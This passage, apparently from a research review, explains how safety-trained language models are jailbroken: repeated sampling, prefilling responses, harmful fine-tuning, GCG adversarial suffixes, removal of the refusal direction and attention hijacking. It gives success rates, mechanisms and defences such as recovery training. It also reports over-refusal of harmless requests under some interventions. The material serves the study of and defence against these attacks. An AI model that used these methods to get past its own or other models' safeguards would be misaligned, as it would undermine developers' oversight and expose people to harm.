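
These results suggest that models refuse most versions of a harmful request but comply with a few, which enough sampling can find. More sampling also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies as harmful, then 1,000 tries will produce at least one false success for 63% of requests, even if the model never complies. False successes are more likely when the input is scrambled, because the model may only decode the request or repeat it back, which a judge can mistake for compliance.

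Hughes and colleagues excluded short replies and near-copies of the request, then read every flagged output themselves and threw out the false positives. Their figures are therefore much more credible than a purely automatic count, although the team counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant information, even if incomplete. Vega and colleagues used human labels on 1,220 examples to set a threshold, so that one flagged reply out of 25 didn't automatically count as a success.

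Without that care, the numbers are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues had two automatic judges grade the same 310,000 replies, and the judges agreed on only 87.6% of them. When the researchers required a "successful" reply to contain specific, usable detail, about two thirds of the requests previously counted as broken on two models no longer qualified. They measured that drop on a different attack, which disguises the request as code, so the drop for misspelt requests could be larger or smaller.

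The repeat tests favour the boundary explanation. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked once and sent each another 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts worked again about 30% of the time. Easy requests account for some of that, but random grading errors would seldom repeat so often. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing, as expected if each exact spelling lies on one side of a boundary. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in which spellings worked, and the models couldn't distinguish the successful prompts from the others.

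The same requests tended to be hard to break across most of the models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request's content still affects how much random variation it takes to get past a refusal. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the attack may eventually break any request. Their data can't confirm or rule this out, because 10,000 straight failures are consistent with any chance of success per try from zero to about 3 in 10,000.

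## How far into the response safety training reaches

An adversarial suffix usually only has to make a compliant opening likely, and the model then supplies the rest of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that this happens because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response and leaves the later ones close to what the base model would have produced. This explains some attacks much better than others.

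### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. At each position k in a response, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Dₖ = Σ p(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) × log [p(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) / q(v | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)].

Here p is the safety-trained model, q is the base model, x is the request, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is the response so far, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

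Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for poems about rain, and its replies can open only with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the trained model gives "Sorry" a 95% probability and "Sure" 5%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence at the first word is 0.95 × log(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.8), or about 1.34. Ten words into a poem, the trained model might give two possible next words 60% and 40% while the base model gives each 50%, a divergence of only about 0.02.

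Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful answers rather than refusals, pairing each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of these answers than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5, so the model's predictions for later tokens were closer to the base model's but not the same.

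### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Safety-trained models of that period opened their refusals almost identically. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues started the *base* models' replies with openings like these and let the models continue. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

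| Opening supplied | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Nobody had trained these base models to refuse. But refusals are common in ordinary text and rarely turn into instructions for the thing refused, so a model trained to continue text will usually keep refusing once its response opens with a refusal. Safety training could therefore produce a nearly perfect score just by making a refusal opening likely, without changing anything after it. The experiment shows only that this shortcut exists, while the divergence curve is evidence that real training takes it.

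### Starting the answer for the model

If a model's safety depends mostly on how its response begins, an attacker who can write the beginning should be able to bypass the safety training easily. Qi and colleagues tested this by prefilling the model's responses with the first few tokens of harmful answers they had collected. Without prefilling, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies to the same requests. The attack succeeded 42.1% of the time with five tokens prefilled and 57.0% of the time with 40. The requests were still in plain English, so gaps in the kinds of input covered by safety training can't explain the failure.

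They illustrate the weakness with an extreme case. Let h be a harmful answer and h₁ its first token. Then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The probability of the whole answer is then 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never gives it and will appear perfectly safe in a test that only sends requests. But if anyone supplies the first token, the model is still certain to complete the answer.

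GCG could optimize suffixes for an affirmative opening alone because the models it attacked were likely to continue from that opening to the harmful answer. If a model has a 0.1% chance of opening affirmatively and a 50% chance of then giving the harmful answer, the answer's overall probability is 0.05%. A suffix that raises the first probability to 90% and leaves the second unchanged raises the overall probability to 45%. If training had also cut the second probability to 1%, the same suffix would raise the overall probability to only 0.9%.

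The same reasoning applies to attacks that only resample, sending a plain request many times with unusual settings for how the system picks tokens. Occasionally a reply doesn't open with the usual refusal, and it is then likely to continue as an answer.

### Why a few steps of fine-tuning undo refusals

Someone who holds a model's weights can also remove its refusals by training it further. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss was highest on the first few tokens of the answers because the safety-trained model gave those tokens the lowest probability. The gradients were therefore largest there, and the model's probabilities changed most.

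A fine-tuning penalty that mainly held the first five tokens' probabilities in place reduced the attack's final success rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation task raised the rate of harmful replies to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate was 3.2%, and the model learned the task almost as well.

This is good evidence that the opening controls refusal in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about the rest of the response, because the test sent plain requests and let the model write its own opening. A model could keep its refusal opening, learn all 100 harmful answers, and still pass the test. Prefilling the restricted model would be a better check.

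### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues addressed this by training models on responses that begin harmfully and then change into refusals, which they called safety recovery examples. In the rain case, a response might read "Soft grey drops are falling on I'm sorry, but I can't write about rain". Ordinary safety data contains nothing like this incoherent sentence, partly because no human annotator would naturally write it.

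They made such examples from 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model trained on a plain refusal, and the other half on a refusal that followed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they added ordinary instructions paired with answers it had given before this training. Meta's original training pipeline was not public, so they applied the training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. Afterward, the model diverged more from the base model at tokens well into the response, and its win rate in a general helpfulness comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

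| Attack | Test requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Unusual sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix | AdvBench (GCG's own test set) | 65.6% | 19.0% |

More refusals alone do not explain the prefilling result. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same model on the same harmful requests, once with plain refusals and once with recovery examples. With 25 tokens prefilled, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on the model trained with plain refusals and 3.8% on the one trained with recovery examples. The protection weakened with longer prefills. The recovery examples had harmful beginnings of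 50 tokens, and with 100 tokens prefilled the attack succeeded 20.9% of the time.

The GCG rows are the most relevant to suffixes. On the same HEx-PHI requests and under the same judge, the retrained model complied about four times as often when attacked with a suffix as when its reply was started with 40 tokens of an actual harmful answer. If a suffix only produced a compliant opening, it should have worked no better than writing the opening directly. The suffix may also make later tokens more compliant, because it stays in the context while the model writes the whole reply. Alternatively, the retrained model may recover less well from "Sure, here is" than from the harmful text in its training examples.

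Shallow safety training therefore explains only part of the weakness to suffixes. It also does not account for how a string of junk can override the opening words of a response, where safety training changed the model most. The lack of depth explains why overriding those words is enough to obtain an answer, but the string's ability to override them looks more like a gap in the range of inputs that training covered.

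### A harmful passage in the middle of a refusal

Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong measure even for prefilling. They let a response begin as a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B, more than 75% of the continuations were harmful. The models tended to continue whatever text came last, even after a safe opening that was sometimes long, so the weak point can't be the opening itself.

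Recovery training only partly protected against this attack. The version of Llama-2 trained on harmful beginnings failed 18.4% of the time when 25 tokens were inserted mid-response, compared with 3.8% when they came at the start. Lyu and colleagues then trained a model to return to its refusal after inserted passages, each time choosing the insertion point that most favoured a harmful continuation. This lowered the failure rate to 2.7%. The model needed training on harmful passages in the middle of responses to recover from them reliably, so gaps in training coverage are a problem for responses as well as requests.

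This version also did much better against GCG, whose success rate on 200 HarmBench requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, a proportionally larger drop than Qi and colleagues obtained. The comparison is only with the original model, so it can't separate the effect of the inserted passages from that of any additional refusal training. GCG's usual target, an affirmative opening such as "Sure", is also a poor choice against a model that can begin that way and then refuse. Training deeper into the response, if done properly, may still remove most of the weakness to suffixes, but this defence needs to be tested with a different target, as Geisler and colleagues did successfully against circuit breakers.

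### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues explained informally why safety training mainly affects the start of a response. Human annotators don't write refusals that begin with harmful text. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful beginning that could be penalised. Later papers have tried to derive the effect from the training itself.

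In November 2025, Bach and colleagues attributed the limited reach of safety training to the way gradients spread over a response. Early tokens depend on less preceding text, so the training signal reaches them more directly. They are also part of the context for every later token, so the weights that shape them receive contributions from many terms of the loss. On this account, the signal weakens with position, and training ends before it has finished changing the later tokens.

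This account is incomplete, because position alone can't prevent learning. Pretraining uses the same token-by-token loss, and models still learn to write the later parts of a document well. Bach and colleagues' main indicator, the number of "base-favoured tokens", is also hard to interpret. These are tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. There were more of them in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, at both early positions (45 against 30) and later ones (35 against 25), and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. But probabilities add up to one, so whenever two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. The count also compared Llama 3.1 as the base model with Llama 3 as the safety-trained one, which adds differences unrelated to safety.

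As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its reply, they also lowered the score of each base-favoured token in proportion to how strongly the base model preferred it. This reduced the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2% without any retraining, and most general benchmarks moved by less than two percentage points. The intervention amplifies differences between the two models, so it would have had no effect if they had agreed completely after the fourth token. Safety training had therefore changed the later tokens in a useful direction, but not strongly enough to overcome a harmful opening.

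Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a proof in place of the general appeal to position. Let hₜ be the expected harmfulness of the whole response, given its first t tokens. Young shows that position t contributes

gₜ = Cov(hₜ, ∇ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

to the gradient of expected harm, where the covariance is over the choice of token t, averaged over the text before it. Suppose that after "Sure, here is" the expected harm is 0.9 whichever word comes next. Then no word is better than another, the covariance is zero, and training learns nothing at that position. Young calls the point after which the harmfulness is settled the "harm horizon" and proves that the gradient vanishes beyond it.

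The proof is sound, but it requires the first few tokens to determine the harmfulness completely, and a reply can open with "Sure" and then decline. A second result relaxes this condition by showing that a position with little influence on harm gets a correspondingly weak gradient. The theorem also applies to training that lowers the expected harm of the model's own responses, as reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning is different because every token of an example refusal has its own loss. Young's derivation of the final divergence treats the positions as having separate parameters, but a model uses the same weights at every position, so learning at the first token may change the model's predictions at later ones. These assumptions are too narrow to support Young's conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment however well the optimisation goes.

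Young's analysis does explain how recovery examples can help, because adding a penalty for failing to turn back creates a training signal beyond the horizon. In the ideal solution, a penalty of strength β adds β to the log-odds of a recovery token, such as "Sorry", at the next position. If the base model has a 1% chance of producing such a token, β = 5 raises that to about 60%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of harmful beginning used in training, and a recovery token doesn't ensure a refusal, since Young's examples of such tokens include "I".

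In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues looked to the base model to explain why safety training mostly affects the start of a response. They use "autoregressive consistency" for a language model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken. Supervised training pushes up the score of each target token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. After "I cannot fulfil your", a base model may already give "request" a probability of 99%, so the push is only 0.01. For an unlikely first word, it is close to 1. Training therefore acts mostly on the words that begin a refusal, because the base model already predicts the rest well.

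Their theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. It assumes that:

- beyond some position, the base model gives the next token of every training response, refusal or harmful answer, a probability above 1 − ε, with ε as small as one likes;
- there are fixed limits on how strongly the weights affect the model's scores, on how sharply its later-token probabilities curve, and on the size of the loss gradient;
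- training takes a fixed number of steps, each small enough to satisfy a bound that depends on those limits.

The probabilities of later tokens therefore stay within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem assumes that training succeeds on the opening of the response.

The near-certainty in the first assumption does not hold in practice. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers, the average probability of the next token rose quickly after the first few positions but settled near 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5, the push is still half its maximum. However, the average may combine many near-certain tokens with a few open choices, in which case the mechanism would still operate at many positions. Part of the effect also comes from the limit on step size, which restricts how far training can move the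 model.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve position in the response. They tracked reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, one that writes out a chain of thought before answering. Over the first 40 steps, the reward rose sharply while refusals came to depend on the chat template. Until about step 100, the model increasingly refused harmless requests that contained alarming words. By then it was earning nearly all the available reward from superficial cues, so the training signal faded and the model had little pressure to learn what users were asking for. Liu and colleagues call this gradient starvation, a term from earlier work on shortcut learning.

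The mathematical argument is only heuristic and uses a simplified model. The behaviour is easier to check. Removing the template made safety-trained reasoning models refuse less, even though the request stayed the same. Making refusals extend deeper into the response would not fix that. A model might learn both a simple cue for when to refuse and a simple way to begin refusing, so this account and the others can all be partly right.

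### Prefilling newer models

Most of the measurements above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models, including recent reasoning models, with 23 prefilling strategies and five variants of each. All 179 requests were unambiguously harmful, and an attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges agreed that the reply gave substantial help. For nearly all the large recent models, at least one prefill worked on almost every request, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

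These rates allow 115 attempts per request, and repetition accounts for part of them. With no prefill, DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful reply to 83% of the requests within 115 attempts. Success also depends on the wording of the prefill. Across six recent models, a generic opening such as "Sure, I can help you with that" succeeded on 19.6% of requests within five tries. An opening that also named the request reached 47.1%, and text that imitated internal system messages reached 73.7%. The best prefills evidently work partly through their meaning, so the near-perfect totals overstate the effect of a generic opening alone. Recent models seem to recover from a generic opening fairly often.

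With reasoning models, an attacker can write the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the answer. Most of the models tested then wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning, though they often refused in the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was more resistant, and all the strategies together succeeded on only 25% of requests when applied to its reasoning. When Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the attack succeeded on at least 99% of requests. GPT-OSS therefore seems to depend on its reasoning stage for refusals, much as older models depended on their first few words. However, a reasoning prefill written to resemble the model's own safety check succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

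Prefilling requires control over how the model runs. Anyone with an open model has that control, and some commercial services have offered prefilling as a feature, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024.

### Moving the decision

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text will determine the rest of a response, and they try to improve that stretch. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. In one version of the training, a simple rule sets the reward by comparing the decision with the known nature of the conversation, so no judge has to read the reply.

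The method was tested on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages so that each one looks innocent. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Asking the models for the new format without training them gave 66.3% and 71.8%, respectively. The trained models also refused more harmless requests. On one test, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

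The per-token divergence between the models before and after training, both using the new format, was now spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. Removing the decision line did more damage than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. Without this line, the model still wrote an assessment but did worse than the undefended original on attacks written by people. They could also make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision.

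Ma and colleagues argue that this design removes the single point of attack that shallow training creates. The overwriting experiment suggests that the point of attack has moved to the model's written decision. An attacker who can prefill the response could write that decision himself, and a suffix search could target the word "comply" instead of "Sure, here is". Training made replies somewhat safer even after a forged decision to comply, so the attack would not always work. But the tests replayed fixed conversations, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers remain an open problem.

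### How much the divergence curve proves

The claim that safety training is *especially* shallow is less well supported than the prefilling results. Once a response contains ten words of a recipe, two competent models will predict many of the same words next, whatever they were trained to refuse. Some of the fall in divergence would therefore appear after any kind of fine-tuning, so the divergence curve can't show on its own that safety is a special case. Qi and colleagues themselves point out that Bill Yuchen Lin and others had already found the same pattern for alignment training in general.

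One would also expect a model that writes coherent text to continue a harmful opening. Nearly all of its training rewards keeping to the subject and style of the preceding text, and reversing abruptly in mid-sentence is a strange thing to learn. The success of prefilling is a security problem for open models, but it doesn't imply that safety training failed at something other training achieves. The recovery experiments are better evidence than the curve, because they changed how the model behaved after a harmful opening and then measured the effect on the attacks.

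A response could also be safe at every token position for a shallow reason. *Alignment-weighted DPO*, an ICLR paper, reports that switching off neurons a model needed for reasoning made its reasoning much worse but left its refusals largely intact. The model was apparently refusing without much reasoning about the request, and training it to keep refusing for another hundred tokens would not by itself change that.

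## What the strings do inside the model

An adversarial suffix can prevent a refusal by changing the first words of the response, where safety training has changed the model most. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the cause in its activations, then edit those activations to test whether the supposed cause has the expected effect. In the small open models they have studied, working suffixes weaken an internal signal that normally leads to refusal, apparently by drawing the model's attention away from the request. The claim that refusal depends on only one such signal is much more doubtful.

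### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones and compared the activations. They recorded them at the chat template's closing markers, so the model had processed the whole request but had not begun its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

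r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

Each combination of layer and marker gives a different r, and the team kept the one that best controlled refusal on a further set of requests. To remove the direction, they replaced every activation x, at every layer and token, with

x − (r̂·x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. To add it, they added r to the activations at a single layer.

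"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested the effect of one direction in the internal activations of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the direction was removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, then declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results are much better evidence than a correlation that the direction causes refusal, because a direction that merely accompanied refusal would probably not control it both ways.

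Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent by editing the weights. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of HarmBench requests, about as many as GCG obtained with a separate suffix for each request (79.5%). The edited models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. For Llama 2, however, the results depended heavily on the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The edited 7B model complied with 79.9% of requests without the prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something besides this direction evidently still made Llama 2 refuse, and the wording of the system prompt didn't fully explain it.

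### A suffix in two dimensions

Arditi and colleagues took an adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Just before the reply, the model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests.

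A toy example shows how this could produce an answer. Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse requests for poems about rain, and each activation has only two numbers. The average activation is (7, 5) for refused requests and (3, 2) for the rest. The difference between them is r = (4, 3), and dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.8, 0.6). An activation's refusal component is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), holds everything else, which here is the subject of the poem.

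| Input | Activation | Refusal component | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a rain poem | (8, 4) | 8.8 | −1.6 |
| Same, with random suffix | (7.9, 4.2) | 8.8 | −1.4 |
| Same, with adversarial suffix | (4.1, 0.9) | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| Same, with r removed | (0.96, −1.28) | 0 | −1.6 |

If the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 6, it writes a poem when the adversarial suffix is added. The poem is still about rain because the other component has hardly changed. The suffix also brings the refusal component close to 3.6, the average for permitted requests, whereas removing r sets it to zero, a value that may never occur in normal use.

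The refusal component falls because of a change in attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally put most of their weight on the request, but with the adversarial suffix the weight moved to the suffix and they contributed less to the refusal direction. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one suffix in one very small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

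### Attention hijacking

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each fitted to a single request, and tested them all on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, so they could compare weak and strong suffixes from the same search.

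Researchers tested where an adversarial suffix has its effect by blocking attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. In 1,000 successful attacks, blocking the path to the chat template's closing markers almost always restored the refusal, while blocking the path to the words of the reply did so only occasionally. The researchers then took failed attacks and replaced the attention output at the closing markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though the failed string was still in the prompt.

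The suffix evidently does more than produce a compliant first word. When Ben-Tov and colleagues began the reply with an affirmative opening themselves, blocking the path from the suffix to the markers still defeated the attack in more than 60% of cases for most suffixes. Prefilling also worked better with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless filler string. This may partly explain why suffixes beat prefilled answers on the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings.

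To measure how much the suffix contributes, let a be the total attention output at the last marker and s the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

D = (s·a) / (a·a).

The scores for all the tokens add up to 1. If the output is a = (2, 0) and the suffix contributes s = (1.8, 0.5), then the suffix's dominance is D = 3.6/4 = 0.9, so nine tenths of the output comes from the suffix. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes were at least 1.5 times as dominant as the other suffixes tested, which included random characters, historical facts and plain instructions to begin the reply by agreeing. The request's own contribution shrank to very little.

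Stronger suffixes tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance and the share of requests on which a suffix worked was 0.55 at layer 20, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The first and last layers showed no such relationship. The pattern also held among attacks that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't merely a result of the model complying.

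Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the relationship by changing the attention directly. Rewarding suffixes for attracting attention from the markers raised their average success rate from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. They also cut the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the markers to a tenth of their strength. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed 60% of the time, this reduced success to 9.3% on Gemma, 16.3% on Qwen and 23.7% on Llama, while general performance dropped by about two points at most. Nobody had optimised these suffixes to overcome the intervention, so the results are evidence about the mechanism but a poor guide to how well the intervention would work as a defence.

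Adversarial strings can't all work by drawing the later layers' attention away from the request, because a prefix can succeed without doing so. *Beyond Suffixes* measured attention from the words of the target reply in a Llama model. The later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens when these formed a suffix, but with a prefix, most layers still attended mainly to the request, even in successful attacks. Only some early layers attended more to the prefix. The measurement doesn't cover the template markers, so it doesn't contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues' main result.

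### Searching against the direction itself

If a suffix works by lowering the refusal component, an attacker might do better to target that component directly instead of the reply "Sure, here is". *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B, keeping GCG's search but replacing its loss with the squared refusal component, measured either at one layer and token ("single") or averaged over all layers and tokens ("all"). The table shows how often the resulting universal suffixes succeeded on new requests, as judged by a search for refusal phrases and two harmful-content classifiers.

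| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix against "single" | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Suffix against "all" | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Cakar and colleagues suggest that the "all" version ranked first because refusal is spread across layers and tokens, but they say a broader target may simply give the search more gradient information. According to the two classifiers, however, neither version got many harmful answers, and the classifiers' results differ on which version was better. As in earlier tests, suppressing the usual refusal phrases was seldom enough to get a harmful answer.

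They also tried a faster search, with the usual affirmative target, on the Gemma 3 family. The search's keyword success rate fell from 58% on the 1B model to 34% on the 4B and zero on the 12B. They speculate that larger models spread refusal over more dimensions, but they measured no activations in that test, and the limited search budget could also explain the fall.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests the effect of strengthening the refusal direction during an attack. GCG suffixes fitted to 100 harmful requests succeeded on only 5% of them when Mistral-7B ran with the direction amplified. Suffixes fitted with full knowledge of the amplification also reached 5%. The only part of the defense they worked against was the detector that decides when to switch the amplification on. For this model at least, restoring the refusal signal seems enough to restore most refusals.

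### More than one direction

Subtracting two averages produces only one direction per layer and token, so the method could not have found several independent ones. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for them. The researchers adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left its replies to harmless requests mostly unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They found cones of such vectors, with up to five dimensions, in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Any mixture of a cone's basis vectors with positive weights also controls refusal.

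Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second direction at right angles to it became weaker in later layers. So they set a stricter test, in which removing either direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, although each new one controlled refusal less well than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction.

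A gradient search might find directions that affect the model's behavior but that no real text would ever change. To check, the team added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded a suffix for suppressing one of the independent directions. The suffixes did suppress it, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, about as many as when the team removed that direction directly. Text can therefore suppress more than one of these directions, though it remains unclear how often ordinary suffixes do. All the searches used the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they seem.

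*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and cases where the model lacks the ability or information to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them had much the same effect. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features that produces the refusal, while other features shape its style. This would explain why a single average direction works so well even though it isn't the whole mechanism.

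### Harm without refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents, and suggested it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a different direction for each. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it, while at the last token of the chat template they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

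Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and it had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to bake a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The refusal direction also pushed the answer to "No" for harmful requests, so the "No" for harmless ones doesn't prove that the model's judgement was unchanged. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues described the refusal direction as a fairly shallow signal that mainly elicits the words of a refusal.

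In *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), role-play prompts lowered the refusal signal in Llama 3.1 8B, but the harm signal stayed high. Requests rewritten to look innocent lowered the harm signal instead, and requests disguised as code lowered both. Once the model had begun a harmful answer, the harm signal came back, strongly for the role-play and innocent-looking requests and weakly for the code. The study did not include GCG.

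In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) averaged the change in activations that each type of jailbreak caused at the end of the request. They then subtracted the resulting vector while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. Subtracting the vector for GCG strings stopped every attack in their sample on two Vicuna models and Qwen1.5 14B, including readable ones such as role-play. A random vector of the same size left 57% to 66% of them working. GCG strings and readable jailbreaks therefore seem to have some common effect inside these models, though they produce it in different ways.

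The harm signal fell under almost all of these jailbreaks. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but a signal can fall and still be fairly high, and the two teams built their harm directions differently. Ball and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, warns that directions of this kind can respond to vocabulary or sentence structure instead of meaning. A suffix attack leaves all the harmful words in place, so a direction that mostly detects words would stay high however the model interpreted the request. The jailbreaks also did more than lower the harm signal, since subtracting their vectors still stopped about half of the attacks on Vicuna 13B after the harm component was removed from those vectors.

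If some models do recognize harm and comply anyway, the attack has left recognition intact but broken the link from recognition to refusal. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its harm signal, as one would expect if most of the recognition came from pretraining and safety training mainly added the link. This is the best evidence from activations that internal depth is low.

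Removing one direction shows that the last step before refusal is easy to disable, but not how much of the earlier computation safety training changed. That computation could be complex even if refusal depends on a single direction. The evidence is also limited because most of the suffix experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody outside the leading companies can run them on the strongest models of 2026.

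### Whether the strings mean anything

The readable fragments that Zou and colleagues noticed in some suffixes lose most of their effect when rewritten in plain English. The dominance scores are consistent with this, since written instructions to begin by agreeing accounted for far less of the attention output than GCG suffixes did.

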